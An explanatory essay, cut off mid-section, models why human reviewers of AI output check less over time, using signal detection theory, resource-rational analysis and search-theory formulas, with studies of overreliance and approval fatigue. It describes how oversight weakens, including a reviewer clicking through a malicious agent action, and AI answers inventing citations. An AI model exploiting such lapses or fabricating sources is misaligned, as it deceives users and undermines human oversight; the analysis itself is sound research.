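# Human reviewers of AI output as agents with limited time, attention and effort

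## What human reviewers of AI output do and how their work can get worse

In human review of AI output, people label, check or approve what an AI system produces. Developers rely on it to train their models, and organisations that deploy AI rely on it to catch mistakes before they do harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and chatbot companies advise users to check the answers. Reviewers include paid labellers, professionals and ordinary users. Their time, attention and effort are limited, and AI systems can produce text, code and requests faster than anyone can read them.

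Psychologists and economists treat people with limited attention as using it sensibly, then work out where that would let errors through. Applying this approach to reviewers requires a careful account of what their work consists of and what it means to do it badly.

### Labelling, checking and approving

The phrase "human in the loop" refers to different jobs with separate histories. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields: aviation, where an operator must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where someone must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses go back into training.

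Much of the training work is comparing answers. A reviewer reads a question, such as whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken boiler, and two answers from a language model, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label, and developers use large numbers of them to train models towards answers that people prefer. Suppose one answer is fluent but cites a statute that does not exist, while the other is clumsy but correct. A reviewer who looks up the statute will pick the clumsy answer, but one who skips that check may well pick the fluent one, and the label will then slightly reward the model for making up citations.

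Some reviewers check finished outputs, such as the replies to patients' messages that some medical record systems now draft. A doctor reads each draft before it is sent. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft to a patient with knee and elbow pain. The draft mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy, stated that no test results were available, and ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited it. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. To approve such a draft responsibly, a doctor has to compare its statements with the patient's record, which takes longer than reading the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always had to edit the drafts,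 and that objective time savings were inconsistent. Doctors also edit drafts to shorten them or add personal details, so these findings do not give a defect rate, the share of outputs that contain an error that matters.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a mailbox, and may ask its user to approve an action before taking it. For example, an agent repairing a program might ask for permission to delete a folder that it has classed as temporary files. The user sees the command but has to decide before seeing any result, usually in the middle of other work, and a wrong "yes" may be irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is trying to get something done with the agent while also being expected to guard against it. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

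The number of requests a reviewer receives may affect how well they answer them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about two guards, pieces of software that decide which of an agent's actions to escalate to a person. One guard escalates five actions a day and the other five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second guard's reviewer is clicking through and misses a malicious action. The example gives reason to doubt that a reviewer's reliability is fixed and that consulting them more often always makes them more useful.

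### Hits, misses and false alarms

In checking and approving, each verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output has a defect** | Hit | Miss (an escaped defect) |
| **The output is sound** | False alarm | Correct approval |

Researchers also use the term overreliance when a reviewer accepts a wrong AI output. The table fits comparisons less well, because the reviewer chooses between answers instead of approving one. The error in a comparison is choosing the worse answer, and the equivalent of habitually approving outputs would be a habit such as picking whichever answer comes first.

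Review gets worse when misses and false alarms together do more damage than before on the same mix of outputs. The approval rate is the easiest measure to record, but it is a poor guide to this. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each see the same 1,000 outputs, 100 of them defective, and each approve 850. Ana flags 80 defective outputs and 70 sound ones, while Ben flags 40 defective outputs and 110 sound ones. Ben therefore misses 60 defects and Ana misses 20, although their approval rates are the same.

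Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and memory, separates two reasons why such counts differ. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Defective outputs look more suspicious on average, but the impressions are noisy and the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread, and it measures how well the reviewer tells good from bad. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and Z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, then

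d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)  and  c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

When the signal is a defect, a reviewer with a higher c needs more evidence before flagging and so approves more readily. The next table adds two ways Ana might change.

| Reviewer | Approved, of 1,000 | Hits, of 100 | Misses | False alarms, of 900 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 850 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 2.26 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 850 | 40 | 60 | 110 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
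| Ana, flagging only clearer cases | 920 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 2.26 | 0.88 |
| Ana, reading every second output and approving the rest | 925 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 1.51 | 1.01 |

When Ana flags only clearer cases, she can still tell good from bad exactly as well as before, but she approves more of the output. She misses 20 more defects, twice as many as before, and raises 50 fewer false alarms, so her wrong verdicts fall from 90 to 60. A manager who tracked plain accuracy would see an improvement. Her review has become worse only if a missed defect does more than two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

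When a reviewer skips every second output, both measures change. Her eyesight and knowledge are the same, but her measured sensitivity (d′) drops by a third because she has no evidence about the half she skipped. A fall in d′ therefore does not establish that a reviewer has become less capable, since she may only have looked at fewer outputs.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Authors differ in what they count as the signal, which can reverse the sign of c. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the task is to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, so a negative c means that a person tends to accept the AI's advice. In that model, this tendency raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and can lower it when the person is more accurate.

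In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone, depending on the design. Those who could only explore the evidence showed no significant shift. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no steadier.

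A hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme in a puzzle rather than catching an AI's mistake, so the effect sizes do not carry over to review work. The experiment does show that changing how AI help is presented can shift a person's threshold without changing their accuracy. When people received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, their threshold also fell between the first ten trials and the last ten, even as their sensitivity rose.

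### Rationality with limited resources

Counts like these don't explain why a reviewer such as Ana would start skipping outputs. One explanation goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a rational strategy must suit both the environment and the limits of the user's mind. Someone choosing among many options may do best to take the first that is good enough, a rule Simon called satisficing. For example, a person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from can stop at the second if all its payoffs exceed $5.

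Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this idea into a general method. They also drew on artificial intelligence research, where a program counts as "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware. A way of thinking is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort, with the cost of the thinking itself counted. In slightly simplified notation, the best strategy h* is

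h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ) | h] }.

H is the set of strategies the person's brain can carry out, and u(result) is the value to that person of the resulting judgement. The cost depends on the time t that the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ that it ties up, and λ, the value of those resources per unit of time in their next best use. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the expected cost of time and effort.

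Suppose an escaped defect costs a reviewer the equivalent of 60 minutes' work. A full reading takes 6 minutes and finds 90% of defects; a skim takes 1 minute and finds 40%. If one output in five has a defect, a full reading saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 60 = 10.8 minutes on average, a net gain of 4.8, against 3.8 for the skim. If only one in twenty has a defect, the full reading loses 3.3 minutes on balance and the skim still gains 0.2. A reviewer who moves from the first situation to the second and adapts sensibly will go from catching 90% of defects to catching 40%, without being any more tired or less competent. (Treating time as continuous gives an optimal checking time for each output.)

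Reviewers don't have to do this calculation consciously. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have mostly found strategies that work well enough, and that people then apply simple rules. Lieder and Griffiths judge a strategy by its average performance over the situations a person meets, so a resource-rational reviewer will sometimes skim an output that needed careful reading. They also judge it only against what the person has had a chance to learn. A reviewer's behaviour therefore depends on what they believe the defect rate to be, and that belief can be badly out of date. The benefit u is the benefit to the reviewer, so a level of checking that is sensible for someone who bears little of the harm from an error may be much too low for the patient or company that bears the rest.

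A resource-rational account of reviewers differs from one based on bias. Mitchell and colleagues attribute poor oversight in part to automation bias (accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong), anchoring on an answer seen first, and a preference for fast, effortless thinking. These labels describe real patterns, but in Lieder and Griffiths' view, psychologists have proposed so many mental shortcuts that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Under a resource-rational model, other things equal, people should check more when errors do more harm or seem more common, and less when checking takes longer. People do not always put in too little effort by this standard. In simple perceptual tasks where the optimum is known, they tend to gather too much evidence before deciding.

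Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, said they adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. People can find good reasons for inattention after the fact, so these accounts are weak evidence that participants were really weighing whether checking was worth the effort.

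### Can the theory fit anything?

If Ana checks less in the afternoon, a modeller can explain it by assuming that attention takes her more effort after lunch, and could have assumed less effort if she had checked more. If the modeller can freely vary λ, which represents this effort, almost any pattern of checking comes out as optimal, so calling it optimal explains nothing. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made the general point in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article. They wrote that the approach does not restrict what may count as a constraint, and so invites overfitting and "just-so" theorising. They proposed allowing only one kind of constraint everywhere, a limit on how much information a mental system can transmit.

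Lieder and Griffiths replied that a single unit for all constraints would not work, because a shortage of time differs from a small working memory. They require modellers either to measure a constraint independently or to test it afterwards. If modellers have to estimate a constraint's weight from behaviour, they should test whether the model predicts other behaviour that it was not built to capture. For reviewers, this would mean estimating how much they value a minute of attention in one setting, then predicting how their checking changes in another where the stakes or the defect rate differ. This is a good rule, but the formula does not include it, so modellers can ignore it. Lieder and Griffiths concede that constraints are hard to measure and that this can make their models hard to refute in practice. They also present the optimality assumption as a way to generate hypotheses, and do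 not claim that people are in fact resource-rational.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, concedes more. He accepts that if anything that hampers performance counts as a constraint, then everyone is resource-rational and no observation could show otherwise. The only claims that evidence could then refute are those about which constraints a person has. He argues for starting with as few constraints as possible, because data can refute a model that omits a real one but may never refute a model that includes one too many. A researcher following this advice would first try to explain Ana's afternoon by the time and effort checking takes and the benefits it brings, and would add tiredness only if that explanation failed. The argument guarantees that this method reaches the truth only in the long run, so it is of limited help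 to a researcher with one data set.

### Three accounts of decline

In the formula, a reviewer's limits are fixed. Lieder and Griffiths note that exhaustion and other factors may change those limits, and that a large enough change requires a new analysis. Tight limits can also leave a reviewer with few options. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers with a fixed budget of time or attention. When the budget is small, workers can't do the task by hand and may not be able to verify the AI's output carefully, so some who would otherwise have avoided the AI rely on it without checking.

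There are three possible explanations for why reviews get worse. One is that the reviewer could find the defect but expects too little benefit from looking to justify the time and effort. Another is that the work tires reviewers, leaving them less able or less willing to concentrate, so the same output gets a worse review late in a session than it would have early on. The third is that even a fresh and willing reviewer misses defects when there is too little time for each output or the output is too hard to judge.

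## The view that reviewers check only as much as it pays

If reviewers check only while the benefit outweighs the effort, even those who are alert, skilled and in no hurry will let some defects through. Lijo (2026) calculates how many in *Counting the Bandages*, using mathematics first developed to find submarines.

### Checking as a search

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the subject to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group during the Second World War. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966, and the US Coast Guard uses it to plan rescues. Koopman's basic assumption concerns how the chance of success grows with effort. Suppose an aircraft flies many short legs over a patch of sea, and each leg has the same small chance of passing close enough to a submarine to detect it, whatever the earlier legs covered. *A Survey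 of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) shows that the chance of every leg missing then shrinks exponentially with the distance flown.

Lijo treats a reviewer's reading in the same way. If an output contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the search time, the average time a reviewer needs to find a defect that is there. With a κ of 5 minutes, the reviewer has an 18% chance of finding the defect in the first minute, a 63% chance within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten. Each extra minute adds less than the one before, because the reviewer may already have found the defect.

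To find a defect, a reviewer has to see it and recognise it as a defect. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) makes a similar distinction between detecting an object and recognising it as the one sought. A reviewer can read a citation to an invented statute, for example, without realising that the statute does not exist. The search time has to cover both steps, so it is longer when the output is long or the subject is unfamiliar.

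### When checking pays

In Lijo's model, an output has a probability q of containing a defect, and never more than one that matters. A defect that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, after which the output is sound. An escaped defect costs c minutes to deal with later, and c is larger than R. The reviewer knows q, counts the whole of c even if someone else will pay it, and decides in advance to check for V minutes. The expected total, in minutes, is

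J(V) = V + q [ s(V) R + (1 − s(V)) c ].

The reviewer chooses the V that makes this total smallest, which means checking for as long as another minute saves more than a minute. After V minutes, the probability that the output has a defect and the reviewer has not found it is q e^(−V/κ). A reviewer who keeps looking finds such a defect at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find saves c − R minutes. The best moment to stop is therefore when

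q e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1.

Setting V to zero in this condition gives the break-even defect rate,

q† = κ / (c − R).

If q is below q†, even the first moments of checking cost more than they save, and the reviewer should pass the output unread. If q is above it, solving for V gives the best checking time,

V* = κ ln(q / q†).

The same condition determines how many defects get through. When the reviewer stops, the probability that the output still contains an unfound defect equals q† = κ/(c − R). The escape rate is therefore q† when checking is worthwhile and q when it is not.

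Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to put right. The break-even defect rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Defect rate q | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of defects found | Escaped defects per 1,000 outputs | Expected total with best checking (minutes per output) | Expected total with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 | 180 |
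| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 | 60 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

With a defect rate of 10%, 1,000 outputs contain 100 defects, and the reviewer finds about 92 of them by checking each output for 12.3 minutes. With a defect rate of 1%, the same reviewer checks each output for 0.8 minutes and finds one or two of the ten defects. In both cases, 8.5 defects get through on average. At 1%, checking is barely worthwhile because it saves only about four seconds per output compared with not checking.

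Lijo claims no new mathematics here. Koopman (1957) had solved the harder problem of dividing a fixed amount of effort among many places. The best plan spends nothing on places where the target is too unlikely, and leaves every searched place with the same chance that the target is there but was missed. Lijo's reviewer has only one place to search, and time has a cost instead of a fixed limit. Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, had already analysed a searcher who bears a cost for time, earns a reward for finding the target, and may stop early or not search at all. Koopman's version is still useful for long outputs, where it implies spending most of the time on the parts most likely to be wrong, such as citations, and possibly none on the rest.

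### A better AI makes the work faster, not cleaner

The column of 8.5s is the model's most surprising result. If a developer cuts an AI's defect rate from 10% to 1%, just as many mistakes reach patients or customers as before, because a reviewer who knows about the improvement checks less, by just enough to cancel it. The benefit is that the reviewer saves time. Any tenfold fall in the defect rate removes κ ln 10 minutes of checking (11.5 in the example), as long as checking is still worthwhile afterwards. Fewer defects escape only once q falls below q† and the reviewer has stopped checking.

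The expected total time lost per output falls from 18.3 minutes to 5.9, so people are better off overall and the reviewer hasn't failed. But someone who bought the better AI to reduce the number of errors reaching customers would be disappointed.

The escape rate is also a rate per output, and faster reviewers can handle more outputs. When the defect rate falls from 10% to 2%, checking and repair together take 4.4 minutes per output instead of 13.3. A reviewer who uses the saved time to review more outputs gets through three times as many a day, and three times as many defects escape. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a review agency: if AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

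*Flow-by-Flow* disagrees with Lijo about how much effort checking takes, arguing that very accurate output can be harder to verify because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Lijo's reviewer also misses a larger share of defects when they are rare (85% at a defect rate of 1%, against 8% at 10%), but only because the reviewer spends less time looking. A high miss rate for rare defects is therefore weak evidence of failing attention unless someone has also recorded how long reviewers looked.

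While reviewers are still checking, an organisation can reduce escaped defects only by changing something other than the AI's accuracy. The most promising target is the search time, κ. Suppose that linking every figure in a report to its source halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even defect rate and the escape rate also halve, to 0.42%. With a defect rate of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. With a defect rate of 1%, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because faster searching makes a more thorough check worthwhile.

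If reviewers must look at every output, a better AI can save only so much time. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, in which experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an attempt at it. If the expert always reviews the AI's work and reviewing gets no quicker, AI can make the job at most 3.7 times as fast.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

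Now suppose the reviewer over-trusts the AI and believes the defect rate is q/m, where q is the true rate and m is greater than one. If the true rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer checks each output for 0.8 minutes instead of the optimal 12.3, and 85 defects per 1,000 outputs escape instead of 8.5. Less checking and fewer repairs save 12.3 minutes per output, but the extra escaped defects, 7.6 per 100 outputs at 600 minutes each, add 45.8 minutes. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per output.

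Provided the over-trusting reviewer still does some checking, Lijo shows that escapes rise by a factor of m and the expected loss is

κ (m − 1 − ln m).

Small errors in a reviewer's beliefs about the AI waste little time. In the example, over-trusting by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes per output. Too much suspicion also loses less than too much trust. Even a reviewer who believes that every output is defective, when one in ten is, wastes only 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure how good the AI is should therefore lean towards suspicion. An organisation that times its reviewers but does not trace escaped defects will get the impression that trust is better, because the over-trusting reviewer looks 12 minutes faster.

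Reviewers can underestimate the chance that a claim is wrong for several reasons. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people decide how closely to examine a claim partly from surface cues such as fluency and confidence. These cues are informative in human speakers, who lose reputation when they are confidently wrong. But training an AI on what readers prefer makes its output equally polished whether or not the content is right. The paper also describes a threshold much like Lijo's. Because deep checking takes effort, people begin it only when a claim seems to need enough scrutiny, and they accept other claims without it.

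Experience corrects such beliefs slowly. After a reviewer has checked 20 outputs and found them all sound, the true defect rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 sound outputs in a row to show that the rate is below 0.85%. A reviewer who has stopped checking gets no further evidence unless they later learn of a defect they let through.

A reviewer can also be wrong about where defects are. For stationary targets, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) compares the chance of detection that searchers expect, given their beliefs, with the true chance. It finds that the true chance under an optimal plan approaches certainty as search time grows without limit. Reviewers seldom have that much time, so looking in the wrong places can greatly reduce their chance of finding defects.

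Lijo suggests that over-trust may explain an experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Over-trust would explain why they were both faster and less accurate. But they may instead have judged GPT-4 accurately and had little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment. Lijo accepts that the published data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

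### Where the formulas fail

The exact results depend on the exponential detection curve. Under that curve, a reviewer who has looked for ten minutes without success is as likely to find a remaining defect in the next minute as in the first. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, judged the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere. Engler defends it on the grounds that even a systematic search has some randomness, because navigators make errors. The curve may fit reviewers whose attention drifts as they read, but it does not fit a reviewer comparing nine figures with nine sources, who has nothing left to check after the ninth comparison.

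Suppose a complete comparison takes 15 minutes and finds every defect, at a steady rate. With the same R and c as before, each minute of checking is worth as much as any other, so the reviewer should check either everything or nothing. Checking everything becomes worthwhile above a defect rate of 15/590, about 2.5%. At a defect rate of 3%, the reviewer checks everything and no defects escape. If the AI improves to 2.4%, the reviewer checks nothing and 24 defects per 1,000 outputs escape, so the better AI leads to more defects in the finished work. The AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment behaved much more like this all-or-nothing reviewer than like the smooth formula.

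Lijo also simulated two other curves. In one, the chance of finding a defect is highest at the start and then falls, as it might if some defects are obvious and others subtle. In the other, it rises, as it might if a reviewer has to understand an output before criticising it. With either curve, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of q, and the escape rate changes as the AI improves. The result about over-trust still holds, because Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes the defect rate is lower never checks more. In 11 of his 12 comparisons, the over-trusting reviewer was faster and let through more defects. In the other, the reviewer was at least as fast and let through at least as many.

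Another assumption is that the reviewer keeps checking for the full V minutes even after finding the defect. If the reviewer stops at the first defect, as Iida's searcher does, the escape rate is 0.84% at a defect rate of 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more defects escape when the AI is better. This happens because the reviewer checks until the chance of a defect in an output that has so far looked clean falls to q†. As a result, 0.85% of the outputs that pass as clean are defective whatever the AI's quality, and fewer of a worse AI's outputs pass as clean.

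The model has no false alarms, so checking for longer never damages a sound output. It also assumes that each output has at most one defect and that repairs always work. False alarms would lengthen the work without adding escapes, and Lijo notes that they would change the exact formulas but not the general result about over-trust. The model would need a larger change to cover defects that a reviewer cannot recognise at all, because the search time for those is infinite and no amount of checking helps.

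### Choosing whether to use the AI at all

Lijo's reviewer always receives an AI's output. Many workers can instead do the task themselves, and this choice affects how carefully they check. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi model a worker who chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent verifying the result. The worker alone succeeds with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Verification catches a share φ(s) of the AI's errors, and the worker then redoes those tasks by hand. The overall chance of success is

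p(d, s) = (1 − d) p_w + d [ p_a + (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w ].

The worker gains from success and loses from failure and from the effort of doing, verifying and redoing tasks. The employer has its own gains and losses, which include only part of the worker's effort. For a given level of verification, the worker's payoff is linear in d, the amount delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. The worker therefore does the tasks manually, delegates them and checks the output, or delegates them without checking.

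In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who counts 30% of the worker's effort. The table applies these figures to three workers who differ in their skill at verification (α) and in how much effort manual work takes them.

| Worker | Verification skill α | Cost of manual work | Best choice for the worker | Tasks done correctly | Employer's gain or loss compared with manual work |
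|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 0.1 | 1.3 | Manual work | 75% | 0 |
| Dan | 0.1 | 1.5 | Delegate without checking | 65% | −2.15 |
| Emma | 0.5 | 1.5 | Delegate and check | 76% | +0.53 |

Doing the task by hand raises the chance of success by ten percentage points over unchecked delegation, and that gain is worth 1.4 units to any of these workers. Manual work takes Chloe 1.3 units of effort, so she does the task herself. It would take Dan 1.5, so he hands the task to the AI, and he is so poor at spotting its errors that checking is not worth his effort. He comes out 0.1 units ahead, while his employer loses 2.15. Chloe and Dan are nearly identical workers, but their error rates differ by ten percentage points. Emma finds manual work as hard as Dan does but is better at checking, and her employer gains from her using the AI.

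Dan knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and makes the best choice for himself. Training him to judge the AI's reliability would change nothing, because he already judges it correctly.

The model's prediction about what happens when the AI improves is also less reassuring than Lijo's. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, manual work is worth only 0.7 units more than unchecked delegation, and Chloe stops doing the task by hand. Her share of correct results then falls from 75% to 70%, or to 65% if she wrongly believes that the AI has improved. Greater skill at verification can also reduce the share of correct results. A worker whose manual work costs 1 unit starts delegating when α reaches about 0.35, and at that point catches only a third of the AI's errors, so the share falls from 75% to 74%.

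These sharp switches come partly from the assumption that payoffs are linear. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as workers delegate more, some workers delegate only part of their tasks, and the change becomes gradual. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty also smooths it. Employers still lose from unchecked delegation in both versions, so the conflict of interest is a more robust result than the abruptness. An organisation's overall error rate may not change suddenly even if the model is right about individual workers.

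Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data from one clinician reading chest x-rays. They do not test the model on behaviour, and they say that the exercise does not validate its causal claims. The clinician judged all 14 possible conditions correctly in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. From these results and the recorded times, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They then estimate how much the clinician cared about success by assuming that this amount of checking was optimal, so the estimate cannot show whether the clinician checked too little. They also leave out cases in which the clinician rejected a correct AI reading, about 5% of the total, because the model does not allow for them.

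### What fatigue, experience and weak accountability would change

The checking model can also represent explanations that compete with it, because each one changes a particular quantity. This takes two additions to Lijo's formula. One is the believed defect rate, written q̂. The other is λ from Lieder and Griffiths' formula, here the price of a minute of checking, which was 1 in the examples above. The best checking time becomes

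V* = κ ln[ q̂ (c − R) / (λκ) ],

where c is now the cost of an escaped defect as the reviewer feels it. The next table starts from a true defect rate of 10% and changes one quantity at a time.

| Explanation | Change | Checking time (minutes) | Escaped defects per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Fatigue slows the search | κ doubles to 10 minutes | 17.7 | 17 |
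| Fatigue makes effort more costly | λ doubles | 8.9 | 17 |
| A run of sound outputs breeds trust | q̂ halves to 5% | 8.9 | 17 |
| Weak accountability | Felt c falls from 600 to 305 minutes | 8.9 | 17 |
| Too little time | At most 5 minutes allowed | 5.0 | 37 |

Weak accountability can do much more damage than this row shows. If reviewers bear only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an escaped defect, their own break-even defect rate is 5/50, or 10%. When one output in ten is defective, they have no reason to check anything, and all 100 defects per 1,000 outputs escape.

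The two effects of fatigue can change checking time in opposite directions. When defects are common, reviewers who search more slowly but care just as much should spend longer on each output, and still miss more. Reviewers who find each minute more tiresome should spend less time. Records of checking times could therefore help show which kind of fatigue reviewers have, although the effect on checking time depends on the defect rate. At a defect rate of 2%, doubling κ shortens the best checking time from 4.3 minutes to 1.7, because many searches are no longer worth the effort.

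Fatigue, growing trust and weak accountability are harder to tell apart. Halving q̂, halving c − R and doubling λ all change the formula in the same way, so they produce the same checking times and missed errors. A researcher who sees reviewers speed up and miss more over an afternoon cannot tell from those figures whether they are tired, have come to trust the AI or have stopped worrying about the consequences. The model fits all three cases equally well, so a good fit is not evidence for one over the others.

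An experiment would have to change one of the quantities directly. Telling reviewers the true defect rate should restore their checking if their trust in the output had grown, but should do little if checking had become more tiring. A rest should help if checking had become more tiring, and do little if trust had grown. Paying reviewers for the defects they catch would make them check for longer in all three cases, so it might solve the problem without revealing the cause. It would not help reviewers whose queue allows them five minutes per output, since they would already check for longer if they could.

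## How far real checking follows cost, stakes and expected error

According to the checking model, reviewers check more carefully when checking is easy, when missing a defect would have worse consequences for them, and when they expect more defects. Researchers have tested the first two predictions on people, and Lijo tested the third on AI reviewers.

### Making a check easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Participants first practised with feedback, so they saw the AI make mistakes, then did the test mazes without it. The researchers measured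 overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept a quarter of them.

The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze and what the AI showed. Half the participants did mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, and the other half did mazes of 50 × 50. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so people could check a suggestion by following the path.

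People who saw only the suggested exit overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where checking a suggestion without the path meant solving a very large maze.

In the second study, another 170 people received the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. A small exploratory study instead made mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue once it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

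These results fit the view that people check when checking takes little effort, but they could also come from people who never weighed the effort against the benefit. Someone who spent ten seconds on every maze would catch more mistakes with a highlighted path than with written directions, and fewer in a large maze than in a small one. The large mazes may also have been too hard for some people, however much they cared.

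The fifth study tested more directly whether people would give up pay to save effort. In five successive choices, 76 people could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for the maze with an explanation started at 50 credits and then moved up or down depending on what they chose. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents. People therefore valued easier checking, but they earned credits only for correct answers, so they may have been paying partly for a better chance of being right.

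### Raising the stakes

The fourth study kept the difficulty of the mazes constant and varied the reward. Each of 114 people did half of their large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. A bonus does not make a maze easier to solve, so people must have chosen to put in more effort. This is stronger evidence for the economising view than the studies of explanations provide.

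Half of these participants saw highlighted paths through the maze and half did not, so the study also allows a rough comparison between easier checking and higher pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated that highlighting the path reduced overreliance by 2.47 units (95% interval 1.72 to 3.36) and that the higher bonus reduced it by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). These figures are coefficients from separate statistical models, not percentage points, but highlighting the path seems to have helped more than raising the bonus fiftyfold. The bonus may also have had a larger effect than it would at work, because each participant experienced both rates and could compare them.

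A reviewer who checked the highlighted path in a maze could always tell whether the AI was wrong. Most review work is different, because many explanations of AI outputs give only a rough idea of what influenced the answer. A reviewer could study such an explanation carefully and still not know whether to accept the output. Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions or to tasks without a single correct answer.

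### When some mistakes become more costly than others

A bonus for correct answers penalises every mistake equally, but at work some mistakes lead to complaints while others go unnoticed. Professional tennis offers a natural experiment with unequal penalties. From 2006, players at major tournaments could challenge an umpire's call that a ball was in or out, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed where the ball had landed. If the umpire was wrong, the crowd saw the call overturned.

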